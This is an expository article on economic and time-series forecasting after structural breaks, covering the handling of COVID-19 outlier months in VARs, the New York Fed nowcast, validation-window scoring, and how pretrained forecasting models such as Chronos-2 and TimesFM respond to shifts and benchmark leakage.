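But Boot and Pick find that when the forecaster is unsure which regime each observation came from, weights that allow for this uncertainty bring larger gains if the regimes differ more, and the gains persist in large samples. In their test on 124 quarters of US output, these weights significantly improved on the standard regime-switching forecast and also beat a range of linear models.

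### Looking up similar stretches

Recent machine-learning methods can search for matches without a list of regimes or a single trigger. They build on pretrained forecasting models, which learn from many series in advance and can then forecast a new one without further fitting. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting*, describe three methods that add a searchable store of past data. The process works roughly as follows:

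1. The forecaster stores many past stretches of data, often with the values that followed each one.
2. The system compares the latest stretch of the target series with those in the store and retrieves the closest matches.
3. The forecasting model combines the matches with the target's own history to produce a forecast.

The methods differ mainly in how they match past stretches to the present and how they use the matches in the forecast. TS-RAG compares a neural network's numerical summaries of each stretch, and a trained component blends what followed the matches into the forecast. Cross-RAG compares the data themselves, then lets the model give less weight to irrelevant matches. TimeRAF also trains the search component.

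Periods that look similar can still have different causes. A steep fall in sales may be the start of a recession or the effect of a strike, and sales in the following months will differ depending on which it was. Sanderink's bound on detecting regimes from a model's inputs also applies to a search for similar periods, because the search can't distinguish two situations that look the same in the data it compares.

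Retrieval also makes test scores harder to interpret. One system may have access to closely related series that other systems lack, and a retrieval store that includes data from after the forecast origin could reveal the outcome. Kong and colleagues want developers to publish what the store contains and when they compiled it, and to rerun the model without the retrieved examples. Replacing those examples with an equal number of recent stretches would also directly test whether similar data improves forecasts more than recent data.

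### The 2008 crisis as a model for 2020

In spring 2020, forecasters had no recent data resembling the COVID-19 recession. In *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery*, Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020) used the financial crisis of 2008 as a guide. Their models combined quarterly output with a monthly indicator, such as industrial production or the VIX. The forecasts used the data available at the end of April 2020, which ran to March for the monthly indicators but only to the end of 2019 for output.

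They tried using the earlier crisis in two ways. First, they fitted the models only on data from around that time. Second, they applied an intercept correction, which added each model's errors from 2008 and after to its new forecasts. For example, the models using the VIX had overestimated growth in the third quarter of 2008 by an average of about 4.3 percentage points, so the correction lowered their estimate for the first quarter of 2020 by the same amount.

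The table shows the average estimates of annualized US growth in that first quarter. The first official figure was −4.8%.

| Monthly indicator | No adjustment | Fitted on 2008–11 only | Corrected by 2008 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | −1.3 | −4.2 | −0.5 |
| Employment | 2.0 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| Corporate credit spread | −0.4 | 1.2 | −2.9 |
| VIX | −0.3 | −7.6 | −4.7 |
| Purchasing managers' survey | 2.1 | −0.7 | −1.5 |
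| Financial conditions index | 3.0 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Average distance from −4.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

Both adjustments helped for five of the six indicators, though most estimates were still far too high. The correction also improved outside forecasts, lowering the median in a survey of professional forecasters from 1.7% to −1.7%.

This is a single quarter, and all six results depend on the same event. Foroni and colleagues could not test the adjustments on the 2008 crisis because they had no comparable earlier crisis to learn from. They considered the Great Depression but thought the economy had been too different then.

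The comparison with 2008 worked less well for the recovery. Without the correction, nearly all the models using industrial production predicted that output would return to its pre-pandemic level during 2021. With the correction, the average forecasts suggested that it might not do so by the end of 2022. US output regained that level in 2021. The financial crisis was therefore useful for estimating how far the models would underestimate the initial fall, but a poor guide to how long the slump would last.

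Foroni and colleagues had good reasons for matching the pandemic to the earlier crisis, including the size of the shocks, the sharp rise in uncertainty and interest rates near zero. They also noted that the pandemic had a different cause, did less damage to financial conditions and brought a faster and stronger policy response. A forecaster in April 2020 could not have known from one earlier crisis which of these features would matter most for the recovery.

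Looking further back, or at other kinds of crisis, adds only a few cases. *Analysis of economic forecasting in the post-epidemic era*, a study of China's recovery, compared COVID-19 with five earlier outbreaks on eight economic indicators. With more indicators than outbreaks, changing how the indicators are weighted can easily change which outbreak looks most like COVID-19. Data from other countries can help, but a worldwide crisis that hits seven countries at once provides much less information than seven separate crises.

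### The same season in earlier years

Weather forecasting offers far more precedents because the seasons return every year. The calendar shows which season is coming, just as it does for days of the week. *Remember the past* (Lang, Lerch and colleagues, 2020) tested whether data from the same season in earlier years improve temperature forecasts.

Weather centers run a physical model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The average of these runs often has a systematic error at a particular place, and their spread captures only part of the uncertainty. Lang and colleagues corrected both with a regression for each weather station. They compared these ways of choosing the training data:

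- **Recent days:** the latest 40 days.
- **Recent days plus season:** the same 40 days, plus 81 days centered on the same calendar date in earlier years.
- **Smooth seasonal model:** four years of data from all seasons, with coefficients that change gradually over the year.

With four earlier years available, the second method has more than 300 training days. The test covered 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, with forecasts 12 to 72 hours ahead. Both methods that used earlier years typically improved the score for the whole range of predicted temperatures by about 3% to 5% over using recent days alone.

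Part of the gain came from having more data, since the second method added old days without removing any recent ones. But lengthening the recent window would probably not have worked as well. Lang and colleagues cite earlier research in which accuracy slowly declined once the window exceeded 45 days, presumably because it reached into a different season. Matching the season let them add data without adding as much bias.

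The test period included March 8, 2016, when the European weather center moved its model to a finer grid. This changed the height of the terrain in the model, which could change its temperature errors. After 40 days, the 40-day window contained only data from the new version, while the other methods still used data from the old one.

At stations on the plains and in the foothills, using earlier years gave better forecasts even in the two years immediately after the weather model changed version. At mountain stations, the advantage disappeared in those two years but returned in a later test period, when the training data included both versions. Matching by season worked well in most places, but in the mountains the model version mattered too.

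A forecaster could match on more than the season, for example by choosing past days with similar atmospheric conditions. Lang and colleagues did not test such methods, and they warn that similarity is hard to define and that enough close matches can be hard to find. Each extra condition makes the matches more relevant but leaves fewer of them. For example, if 324 days come from the right season and two further conditions each hold on a quarter of days, independently of each other, only about 20 days meet both, half as many as in the 40-day window.

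## What should be done with the pandemic months?

The most extreme months of the COVID-19 pandemic are now part of forecasters' data, but a forecast period without another pandemic will probably look nothing like them. A forecaster has to decide whether to use these months for fitting models, for comparing models, or for neither.

US payroll employment fell by about 15% from March to April 2020, nearly 16 times the previous record monthly fall, according to *Addressing COVID-19 outliers in BVARs with stochastic volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022). Suppose a 24-month validation window has one error of 16 and 23 errors of 1. The large error then contributes 256 of the total squared error of 279, or 92%, so the choice of model can depend almost entirely on that month.

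### How a few months distort a fitted model

Least squares, the standard way to fit a regression, also gives large errors a lot of influence. For example, suppose a series has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and each value is on average half the previous one. To estimate that fraction, the forecaster multiplies each value by the one before it, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squared earlier values. With 100 months of data, this gives about 50/100, or 0.5.

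A month at −16, a rebound to +8 and a return to zero would add −128 to the numerator and 320 to the denominator. The estimate would then be −78/420, or about −0.19, and the fitted model would predict a fall after every rise.

Much the same happened to vector autoregressions (VARs), which forecast several series together. Hartwig (2022), in *Bayesian VARs and prior calibration in times of COVID-19*, fitted a standard VAR to quarterly US data. Adding the data from 2020 to early 2022 changed the coefficient linking employment to its previous value from 1.28 to −0.12. When Carriero and colleagues fitted a standard VAR to monthly data up to April 2020, it predicted that employment would fall by about another 11% in May, but employment rose.

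### Four ways to limit their influence

The simplest treatment is to leave the months out. In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, Schorfheide and Song (2021) published forecasts each month from April 2020 to August 2021, using 11 monthly and quarterly US series. They fitted their model only on data up to January 2020. For later work, they recommend leaving out March to June 2020 and using everything after that.

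Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, keep the months but allow for larger shocks:

y_t = C + B₁y_{t−1} + … + B_p y_{t−p} + s_t ε_t.

Here y_t contains the values of all the series in month t, C and the Bs are coefficients, and ε_t contains shocks of the usual size. The scale factor s_t is 1 through February 2020. March, April and May 2020 each have their own factor, and after May the amount by which s_t exceeds 1 shrinks by a fixed percentage each month.

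Fitting this model amounts to dividing each month's data by s_t, which weights its squared error by 1/s_t². Lenza and Primiceri estimated factors of about 17, 70 and 20. April 2020 had the factor of 70, so it had about 1/4,900 of an ordinary month's weight. In the example above, a factor of 16 for the two months after the fall would bring the estimated link back to 0.49.

Carriero and colleagues estimate which months are extreme instead of specifying them in advance. In their model, the volatility of each series drifts slowly, but each month it has a small chance of jumping to between 2 and 20 times its usual level for that month only. Their preferred version also allows for smaller, more frequent outliers. Conventional models with changing volatility have only the slow drift, so they treat a sudden jump as the start of a longer volatile period.

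*Pandemic Priors* (Cascaldi-Garcia, 2022) adds a dummy variable for each month from March to August 2020. Each dummy is 1 in its own month and 0 in all others, and its coefficient can differ from series to series. The model leaves these coefficients almost unrestricted, so they absorb nearly all of what was unusual about each month. The other coefficients are then estimated almost as if those months had been left out.

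The six months were only about 1% of Cascaldi-Garcia's sample, but how the model treated them changed its March 2022 forecasts. Without dummies for those months, the model predicted that unemployment would start rising almost immediately, while with them it predicted about eight months of falling unemployment first. US unemployment did stay below 4% over the following year, but this comparison covers only one forecast date.

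Not every series was extreme in 2020. In *Essays on Robust Time Series Estimation and Forecasting*, Kim (2026) applied a statistical method to five US series and identified the first pandemic months as outliers for production, consumption, unemployment and payrolls, but not for inflation. Leaving out those months for every series, or scaling them all by a common factor, therefore discards fairly ordinary inflation data. Carriero and colleagues also tried a version with the same outliers in all series and found no advantage.

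*Large datasets for the Euro Area and its member countries* (2024) offers users two options. One treats data on the real economy, such as industrial production, as missing for 2020–21 and fills the gaps using prices and financial data. The other keeps the original figures.

### Why fitting and forecasting need different treatment

Lenza and Primiceri accept leaving out the pandemic months for estimating coefficients. Their own method gives those months almost no weight, so the two approaches produce very similar coefficients. But forecasting also requires an estimate of how large future shocks will be, and a forecaster who drops the months assumes that shocks return to their normal size immediately.

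Lenza and Primiceri instead assumed that the excess in shock size would shrink by about 20% a month. If shocks were 20 times as large as usual in May 2020, they would be about 16 times as large as usual in June and 2.3 times in May 2021. The resulting forecast ranges were much wider than those from a model fitted only on data from before the pandemic.

Data up to May 2020 could not show how fast the excess would shrink, so the width of the later ranges depended on the assumed rate. Schorfheide and Song tried the method again in January and July 2021, when more data were available. The central forecasts were mostly similar to those from dropping March to June 2020, but the ranges were much wider, and unreasonably wide for GDP, because the estimated scale factor was shrinking too slowly.

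The two findings are compatible, because assuming normal shocks was risky in June 2020 but much more reasonable a year later. Lenza and Primiceri also softened their conclusion. They wrote in their 2020 abstract that ignoring the pandemic data "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but in the abstract of *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022) they wrote only that it "may". Schorfheide and Song kept the same conclusion in the version they published in 2024.

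Carriero and colleagues also evaluated uncertainty, scoring each model by the logarithm of the probability density that its one-month-ahead forecast had assigned to the actual outcome. This score penalizes ranges that are too narrow or too wide. The table shows total scores relative to a conventional model with changing volatility, where higher is better.

| Model | 1985–2007 | March 2020 to Feb 2021 | July 2020 to Feb 2021 | 1975 to Feb 2021 |
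|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large outliers | −9.7 | 232.6 | −1.4 | 334.8 |
| Large and small outliers | −41.9 | 225.3 | 3.2 | 244.1 |
| Extreme values treated as missing | −6.6 | −739.5 | −66.2 | −782.8 |
| Constant volatility | −385.4 | −8,167.4 | −617.9 | −9,200.0 |

Treating extreme values as missing produced poor forecasts during the pandemic because it understated the chance of further extremes. Dummy variables for every month since March 2020 had the same weakness. They gave central forecasts similar to those of the outlier models, but much narrower forecast ranges.

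### The forecast's starting point

Extreme months also affect forecasts directly, because a VAR calculates its forecasts from the latest data. Suppose each value is on average 0.9 times the previous one. A reading of −15 then lowers the forecast for 12 months later by about 4.2, even if the forecaster estimated the 0.9 entirely from older data.

Schorfheide and Song's model treated the April 2020 collapse as an ordinary shock with lasting effects, even though they had fitted it only on data up to January 2020. In May 2020, it predicted that GDP would stay 15% to 20% below its pre-pandemic level, and unemployment above 13%, until the end of 2021. Instead, GDP returned to its earlier level and unemployment fell below 6%. Professional forecasters, who could use their judgment, predicted a much faster recovery than the model did. From July 2020 onwards, the model's forecasts were about as accurate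 as theirs.

Boug, Hungnes and Kurita (2026) tested two corrections for extreme values at the end of a sample. An additive correction assumes that the extreme value does not carry over into later months, while an innovational correction lets it carry over through the model's usual dynamics. The additive correction gave better forecasts of household consumption after the pandemic than either the innovational correction or no correction. It would be the wrong choice after a shock with lasting effects, and the forecaster has to choose before knowing whether the effects will last.

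### Which treatments have held up?

Hartwig compared several treatments on forecasts for early 2020 to early 2022. Bayesian VARs pull their coefficients towards simple values, much as ridge regression does, and he also found that the pandemic can distort the strength of that pull. Forecasters usually set the strength automatically, and in the common "Minnesota prior" it depends on how variable each series has been. With the pandemic data included, employment appeared about 6.5 times as variable as before, which made the prior on its coefficients about 42 times tighter.

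Hartwig's alternative measures variability with medians, which a few extreme values hardly affect. The table shows the typical one-year-ahead forecast error for VARs with 20 series.

| Treatment of shocks | GDP, usual prior | GDP, median-based prior | Consumer prices, usual prior | Consumer prices, median-based prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant volatility | 11.92 | 4.68 | 3.25 | 1.96 |
| Frequent extremes allowed | 3.48 | 4.68 | 2.88 | 2.12 |
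| Changing volatility | 3.46 | 4.59 | 2.54 | 1.75 |
| Lenza and Primiceri | 3.44 | 6.78 | 2.35 | 1.56 |
| Repeat the last value | 5.64 | 5.64 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

In every model that allowed for larger shocks, the usual prior gave better GDP forecasts and the median-based prior gave better inflation forecasts. The usual prior is tighter, so it reduced the overreaction to the collapse in output but also weakened the links that helped predict rising prices.

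Hartwig judged the 20-series version of Lenza and Primiceri's model the most accurate overall, but with the median-based prior it was the worst of the four VARs at forecasting GDP a year ahead. Each figure comes from only about six overlapping forecasts, so the ranking is weak evidence. The number of series made a clearer difference. With six series instead of 20, the three treatments that allow for larger shocks had GDP errors of 8.7 to 10.9 under the median-based prior.

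Kim tested his method over a longer period, making forecasts every month from March 2020 to June 2023. The method squares small errors when fitting the model but penalizes large ones only in proportion to their size. Compared with a standard VAR, it greatly improved some payroll forecasts but made little difference to most others.

Kim also tested a version of the outlier model from Carriero and colleagues. By squared error, it did no better than the standard VAR in 18 of 20 comparisons. Its typical error in forecasting unemployment was 39% lower than the VAR's one month ahead but 5.6 times as high a year ahead. Kim used five series, whereas Carriero and colleagues used 16. When Kim repeated the test with 16, the outlier model improved forecasts of financial series but not necessarily of macroeconomic ones. The model's good scores for uncertainty therefore did not carry over to its central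 forecasts.

How a model specifies changing volatility may matter less for central forecasts once the first months of the pandemic have passed. *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions* (2026) compares 19 models on forecasts made from the end of 2020. The choice of volatility specification changed the accuracy of the central forecasts by less than 1%, though it affected the scores for uncertainty.

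The evidence supports giving March to June 2020 little weight when fitting a model, but no method of doing so has been consistently best. Dropping those months is a reasonable default for central forecasts, as long as the forecaster separately considers how large future shocks might be.

### The New York Fed's nowcast

A nowcast estimates economic growth in the current quarter before the official figure comes out. The New York Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, began publishing one in April 2016 and suspended it in September 2021. Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023) explain in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* that the pandemic's extreme data had made the model hard to estimate.

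The New York Fed relaunched its nowcast in September 2023. The new model allows for changing volatility and outliers, and includes a "COVID factor" that captures movements shared by several series from March to September 2020. The bank was still publishing the nowcast on August 28, 2026, according to its *Applied Macroeconomics & Econometrics Center* page.

To test the new model, the bank reconstructed what it would have estimated in 2020 from the data available each week. The table shows annualized growth rates.

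| Quarter of 2020 | Lowest and highest estimates reported | Final estimate | First official figure | Width of final 68% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | −143.1% (low) | −36.6% | −32.9% | 2.8 points |
| Third | −54.1% to +51.0% | +24.9% | +33.1% | 2.7 points |

The final estimates captured the collapse and the rebound, but their 68% ranges were much too narrow, since the error in both quarters exceeded the full width of the range. The −143.1% estimate came in early May, after the April employment figures, and is lower than any official growth rate can be.

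The reconstruction also benefits from hindsight, because a forecaster in April 2020 could not have known that a special factor would be needed only until September. A dated COVID factor helps a model handle old pandemic data, but it will not help in the next crisis unless someone adds a new factor.

### The same months in a validation window

When comparing models, a forecaster can include the extreme months, leave them out or limit their influence. Suppose model A misses by 1 unit in each of 23 ordinary months and by 16 in one extreme month, while model B misses by 1.2 and 15.6.

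| Scoring method | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared errors, all months | 11.63 | 11.52 | B |
| Squared errors, extreme month left out | 1.00 | 1.44 | A |
| Squared errors, with each error capped at 3 | 1.33 | 1.76 | A |
| Absolute errors, all months | 1.63 | 1.80 | A |

Model B wins the first comparison only because it was 0.4 units closer to an outcome that both models missed by a wide margin, which could easily be luck. But with capping, a model that missed the extreme month by 4 would get the same score for that month as one that missed by 16.

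For assessment, neither including nor excluding the month gives the right answer. If such a month occurs once in 20 years, model A's long-run MSFE is about 2.1. The full window gives 11.6, and the window without the extreme month gives 1.0. A forecaster can instead estimate the two kinds of error separately and choose the probability of an extreme month, p, explicitly:

expected MSFE = (1 − p) × ordinary MSFE + p × extreme MSFE.

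By this measure, model B is better only if more than about one month in 30 is extreme. Using the 24-month window amounts to assuming that one in 24 is. Even if extreme months are that common, model B is the right choice only if its small advantage in the extreme month would recur, and a single month is very little evidence of that.

In Carriero and colleagues' comparison, their preferred model outscored the conventional one by 244.1 from 1975 to February 2021, but 222.1 of that lead (91%) came from the four months from March to June 2020. In 1985–2007, the conventional model scored better. A forecaster choosing between them is therefore largely deciding how much to prepare for another shock like the pandemic.

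An error that all the models share can also hide real differences between them. If two models both miss the extreme month by 16, but one has half the other's squared error in the remaining 23 months, its relative MSFE is still 0.96. This may partly explain why, in forecasting payrolls one month ahead, Kim's method appeared no better than the standard VAR by squared error but had a 13% lower average absolute error.

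Schorfheide and Song advise judging forecasts for the first months of the pandemic separately, because later performance is probably a better guide to the future. *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* (2026) similarly reports separate US inflation results for 1990–2019, 2020–21 and 2022–25. Its proposed method generally did worse than its competitors in 2020–21, although it ranked first for forecasts 12 months ahead. In 2022–25 it did about as well as its competitors. An average over all three periods would not have shown these changes.

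Two years may still be too long for one block. In *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026), the proposed models' cumulative errors relative to the benchmark's rose slightly for most series at the start of the pandemic, then fell sharply before the end of 2021.

Forecasters who leave months out also need to say whether they are excluding forecasts made in those months or forecasts of those months. April 2020 is the outcome for a 12-month forecast made in April 2019, and part of the input data for forecasts made in summer 2020. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024) leaves out forecasts made from March to June 2020, purely for simplicity. The econometric models in that test still made some large errors, mainly in the second half of 2020.

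### The inflation surge was a different problem

Treating the extreme months of 2020 carefully did not help forecasters predict the rise in inflation that followed. In late 2020, Schorfheide and Song's model and the professional forecasters both predicted that US inflation would stay around 2% throughout 2021. In January 2021, dropping the pandemic months, scaling them or including them as normal data all gave similar central forecasts for inflation.

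Hartwig's results suggest that including more series could have helped. With the median-based prior, the VARs with 20 series had typical errors of 1.6 to 2.1 in forecasting consumer-price inflation a year ahead, compared with 3.0 to 6.1 for those with six. However, his tests used revised data and ended in early 2022, before the surge was over.

Forecasters have less reason to exclude the inflation surge from their data than the employment collapse of April 2020. The collapse was extreme but brief, whereas inflation stayed high for many months, so forecasts that assumed a quick return to 2% were repeatedly too low. Such persistent errors can indicate a location shift. Excluding the whole surge would remove the evidence needed to tell whether the process has changed. Kim's outlier method flagged only one month of the surge, July 2022.

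*Limits of Forecasting in the Face of Economic Shocks* (Soukup, 2025) examined the Czech finance ministry's forecasts of GDP and inflation from 2006 to 2024. It found that they became significantly less accurate after the 2008–09 financial crisis, the start of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Because three such shocks occurred in 19 years, an evaluation that left them all out would overstate the likely accuracy of the ministry's next forecasts.

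## Do pretrained forecasting models avoid the problem?

Most of the methods discussed so far learn from one series or a small group of related ones, so they have little relevant data after a break. Pretrained forecasting models, which the retrieval methods above build on, can draw on patterns from a very large number of other series. Two leading examples are Amazon's Chronos-2, with 120 million parameters, and Google's TimesFM 2.5, with 200 million.

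### Forecasting without fitting

Developers typically train a pretrained forecasting model by hiding parts of many series and adjusting the model's parameters until it predicts the hidden values well. The parameters then stay fixed. To forecast a new series, the forecaster supplies its recent values, called the context, and the model returns a forecast, usually with a range of likely values. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting.

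Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing BISTRO*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), explain how fixed parameters can still treat each series differently. Many pretrained models use a mechanism called attention, which scores how relevant each part of the context is to the forecast and turns the scores into weights:

weight on part i = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score) over all parts.

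Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The model recalculates the scores for every new context, so the weights can shift towards different dates when the data change. In a VAR, each past value keeps the same coefficients until the forecaster re-estimates them.

Koyuncu and colleagues argue that attention lets a model adapt to structural breaks without re-estimation. Chen and Wang (2026) caution in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* that weights that depend on the input do not by themselves describe how the process changes over time.

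Pretraining could still help after a break, because the model only has to recognize a pattern rather than estimate one from a few observations. It can also learn from far more breaks than one series contains. In *MACROCAST*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) trained a small model on about ten million artificial series, some with sudden steps, spikes or regime switches.

Pretrained models look promising when there is little history to train on. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (Jerome and Simon, 2026) compared them on 30 public datasets with standard methods, such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing, fitted on between 2% and 100% of the training data. The best pretrained model beat the standard methods at every training size on 16 datasets. On eight others, the standard methods needed at least 20% of the training data to match it, and on the remaining six they needed 5% or less. One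 of those six was an average of US macroeconomic series, where a standard method did better with only 21 months of training data.

The recent past still affects the forecast through the context, and the forecaster has to decide how much of it to include, which is much like choosing an estimation window. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) reports that TimesFM's average percentage error on second-by-second traffic counts was 36% with 180 seconds of context, 21% with 1,260 and 22.5% with 2,460.

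### What rescaling the input removes

Chronos-2 and TimesFM normalize their input. Chronos-2 subtracts the context's mean and divides by its standard deviation, forecasts on that scale, and then reverses both steps to return the forecast to the original scale. TimesFM does much the same with running averages.

If every value in the context is multiplied by a positive number a and raised by b, the mean becomes a × m + b and the standard deviation becomes a × s. The normalized context is exactly the same as before, so

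forecast for (a × x + b) = a × (forecast for x) + b.

Suppose a series alternates between a low and a high value, and the model has picked up the pattern. The table shows its next two forecasts after different changes.

| Situation | Context | Forecasts | Outcomes | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old regime | 90, 110, 90, 110 | 90, 110 | 92, 112 | 2 |
| Everything 1,000 higher | 1,090, 1,110, 1,090, 1,110 | 1,090, 1,110 | 1,092, 1,112 | 2 |
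| Everything halved | 45, 55, 45, 55 | 45, 55 | 46, 56 | 1 |
| Level rises by 50 after the forecast origin | 90, 110, 90, 110 | 90, 110 | 142, 162 | 52 |
| High and low values swap places after the origin | 90, 110, 90, 110 | 90, 110 | 112, 92 | 20 |

In the second and third rows, the whole context comes from the new regime, and the model is as accurate as before relative to the size of the series. A model that always forecast the old mean of 100 would miss by about 1,000 in the second row. In the last two rows, the context shows no sign of the change, so normalization cannot help. The last row has the same two outcomes as the first but in a different order, so a comparison that ignored order would show no change.

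A break inside the context is an intermediate case. If the first half of the values are around 100 and the second half around 150, the mean is 125, which is wrong for both regimes. The network can still detect the step, but a forecast that leans towards the mean will be too low.

In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found such a bias in three pretrained models on simple artificial trends and cycles. On an index where 0.5 means no bias, Chronos-2 averaged 0.69, Toto 0.66 and Moirai 0.80. All three also reacted too weakly to exponential growth. Further training on exponential series improved several of Chronos-2's scores on them by more than 50%, so normalization does not make such growth impossible to forecast. But training Chronos-2 on all 28 kinds of artificial series at once brought only small gains.

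Giving the model a leading indicator may not help much either. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues supplied a second series that revealed the future exactly, Chronos-2's error on random walks fell only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of a simple benchmark. On real river-flow data, adding upstream readings cut a small linear model's error by 24% and Chronos-2's by 6%, although the two ended up about equally accurate.

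### Nine shifts in traffic data

If normalization removes changes in level and scale, a large difference between old and new data may not cause large forecast errors. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested this in *Severe but Harmless* by forecasting road traffic with Chronos-2 and TimesFM. They used speeds from 207 sensors in Los Angeles and 325 in the San Francisco Bay Area, and vehicle counts from 716 sensors in San Diego. The models forecast 12 steps ahead, which is one hour for speeds and three hours for counts.

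For each dataset, Bishi and colleagues compared weekdays with weekends, peak with off-peak hours, and most of the sensors with a group in a separate area. They measured the distance between the two sets of readings in three ways:

- **Wasserstein-1 distance** sorts both sets of readings from lowest to highest and averages the gaps between matching positions.
- **The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic** is the largest difference between the shares of readings in the two sets that fall below any given value.
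- **Mean difference** is the absolute difference between the two averages.

The table shows the Wasserstein-1 distance and the change in each model's mean absolute error. Distances are in miles per hour for the first two datasets and vehicles per 15 minutes for San Diego, so they are comparable only within a dataset.

| Dataset | Shift | Distance | Chronos-2 error | TimesFM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
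| Los Angeles | Weekend | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| Los Angeles | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| Los Angeles | Other sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| Bay Area | Weekend | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| Bay Area | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| Bay Area | Other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| San Diego | Weekend | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| San Diego | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
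| San Diego | Other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

Error fell in seven of the nine settings. Off-peak hours had the largest distance in each dataset, and both models did better on them. San Diego weekends had the smallest distance in their dataset on all three measures, yet Chronos-2's error rose by 29% on them. Across the nine settings, the rank correlation between Wasserstein-1 distance and the change in error was −0.47, which could easily be chance (p = 0.20).

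This pattern arises partly because off-peak traffic is easier to forecast. When Bishi and colleagues measured how much skill the models lost relative to a historical average, the correlation was 0.02, though San Diego weekends still had the largest loss. The count of seven also depends on the error measure, because Chronos-2's percentage error for San Diego rose by 63% in off-peak hours, when there were few vehicles.

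Normalization doesn't fully explain the result. Calculating the distances on normalized data should have made them more useful, but the correlation across all 18 combinations of model and setting was still negative, at −0.56 for Wasserstein-1. All three measures ignore the order of the readings, so they can miss a change in the daily pattern, like the one in the last row of the earlier example.

### When the ranking changed at the weekend

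Bishi and colleagues also checked whether each shift changed the ranking of the models. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

Kendall's tau is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In eight of the nine settings, tau was at least 0.867. For San Diego weekends it was 0.333, which means that five of the 15 pairs among the six models swapped order. Chronos-2 fell from second place to fifth, and the historical average overtook both pretrained models. A forecaster who used San Diego weekdays as a validation window would have chosen badly for the weekend.

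The problem occurred mainly on Saturdays, when Chronos-2's error was 67% higher than on weekdays. On Sundays it was only 2% higher. The 128-hour context may explain this. At noon on a Saturday, it went back only to early Monday, so it included no earlier Saturday. By Sunday, it included Saturday's data. Bishi and colleagues tried contexts of 24 and 48 hours, which did not solve the problem, but a context longer than a week would be a better test.

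The table shows how other remedies affected the average error on San Diego weekends, in vehicles per 15 minutes. Graph WaveNet is a neural network trained on the traffic data itself.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2, unchanged | 26.14 |
| TimesFM, unchanged | 23.82 |
| Chronos-2, adapted to each new context | 27.80 |
| Model chosen by timestamp | 21.57 |
| Graph WaveNet, trained on weekdays only | 24.67 |
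| Graph WaveNet, trained on weekends only | 15.60 |

Adapting Chronos-2 to each context improved its weekday validation score by 13% but made its weekend forecasts worse. Bishi and colleagues got better results by choosing the model with the lowest validation error separately for weekdays and weekends. They used Chronos-2 for weekdays and the historical average for weekends. This also lowered the error over the whole week to 20.46, compared with 21.70 for Chronos-2 alone.

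The Graph WaveNet results suggest that accuracy depended on having weekend data rather than on having more data. With a training set the same size as the weekend one, the model's error was 15.35 using data from the whole week and 29.27 using only weekday data.

Weekends are an easy regime to handle because their dates are known in advance and there are many earlier examples. A new road layout would have neither advantage. The San Diego result is also less certain for TimesFM than for Chronos-2. When Bishi and colleagues resampled the days, the 95% interval for the change in error was −2% to +20% for TimesFM and +13% to +45% for Chronos-2.

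### Why benchmark wins are weak evidence

Pretrained models often do well on benchmarks (standard collections of test series), but they may have trained on the same data. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data behind 22 published models. Only about 24 of 401 datasets (6%) had never been used to train any model. Overlaps are hard to find because the same data can appear under several names. In documented cases, leakage between training and test data improved scores by more than 50%.

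This also affects Jerome and Simon's comparison, which includes the pretrained model Lag-Llama. One of their datasets covers Australian electricity demand, which Meyer and colleagues found in Lag-Llama's training data.

Leakage can happen even if the test series was never in the training data. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid in 2024, in which a model forecast metro trips without training on any metro data. Its average error was 439 when its training data on buses, trains and roads stopped before the test period, but 248 when they continued through it. The bus, train and road data from the test period contained information about metro trips in the same period.

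Meyer and colleagues then tested whether this could make a model appear able to forecast a crisis. They trained two versions of a small transformer on 484 series, including seven share indices but not the US S&P 500. The first version's share data ended in December 2019, and the second's ended in December 2020. The second version's average error in forecasting the S&P 500 up to May 1, 2020 was about 190, compared with 217 for the first. Their errors were almost equal for the rest of the test. The second version had learned the shape of the COVID-19 crash from the other share indices, which no forecaster could have done before the crash.

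A model trained on data up to 2025 may therefore pass a test on 2008 or 2020 because its training data included those years. Meyer and colleagues recommend using only test data from after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. For a new model, that leaves only a short and very recent period, so the forecaster is again relying on a recent validation window, with its usual problems.

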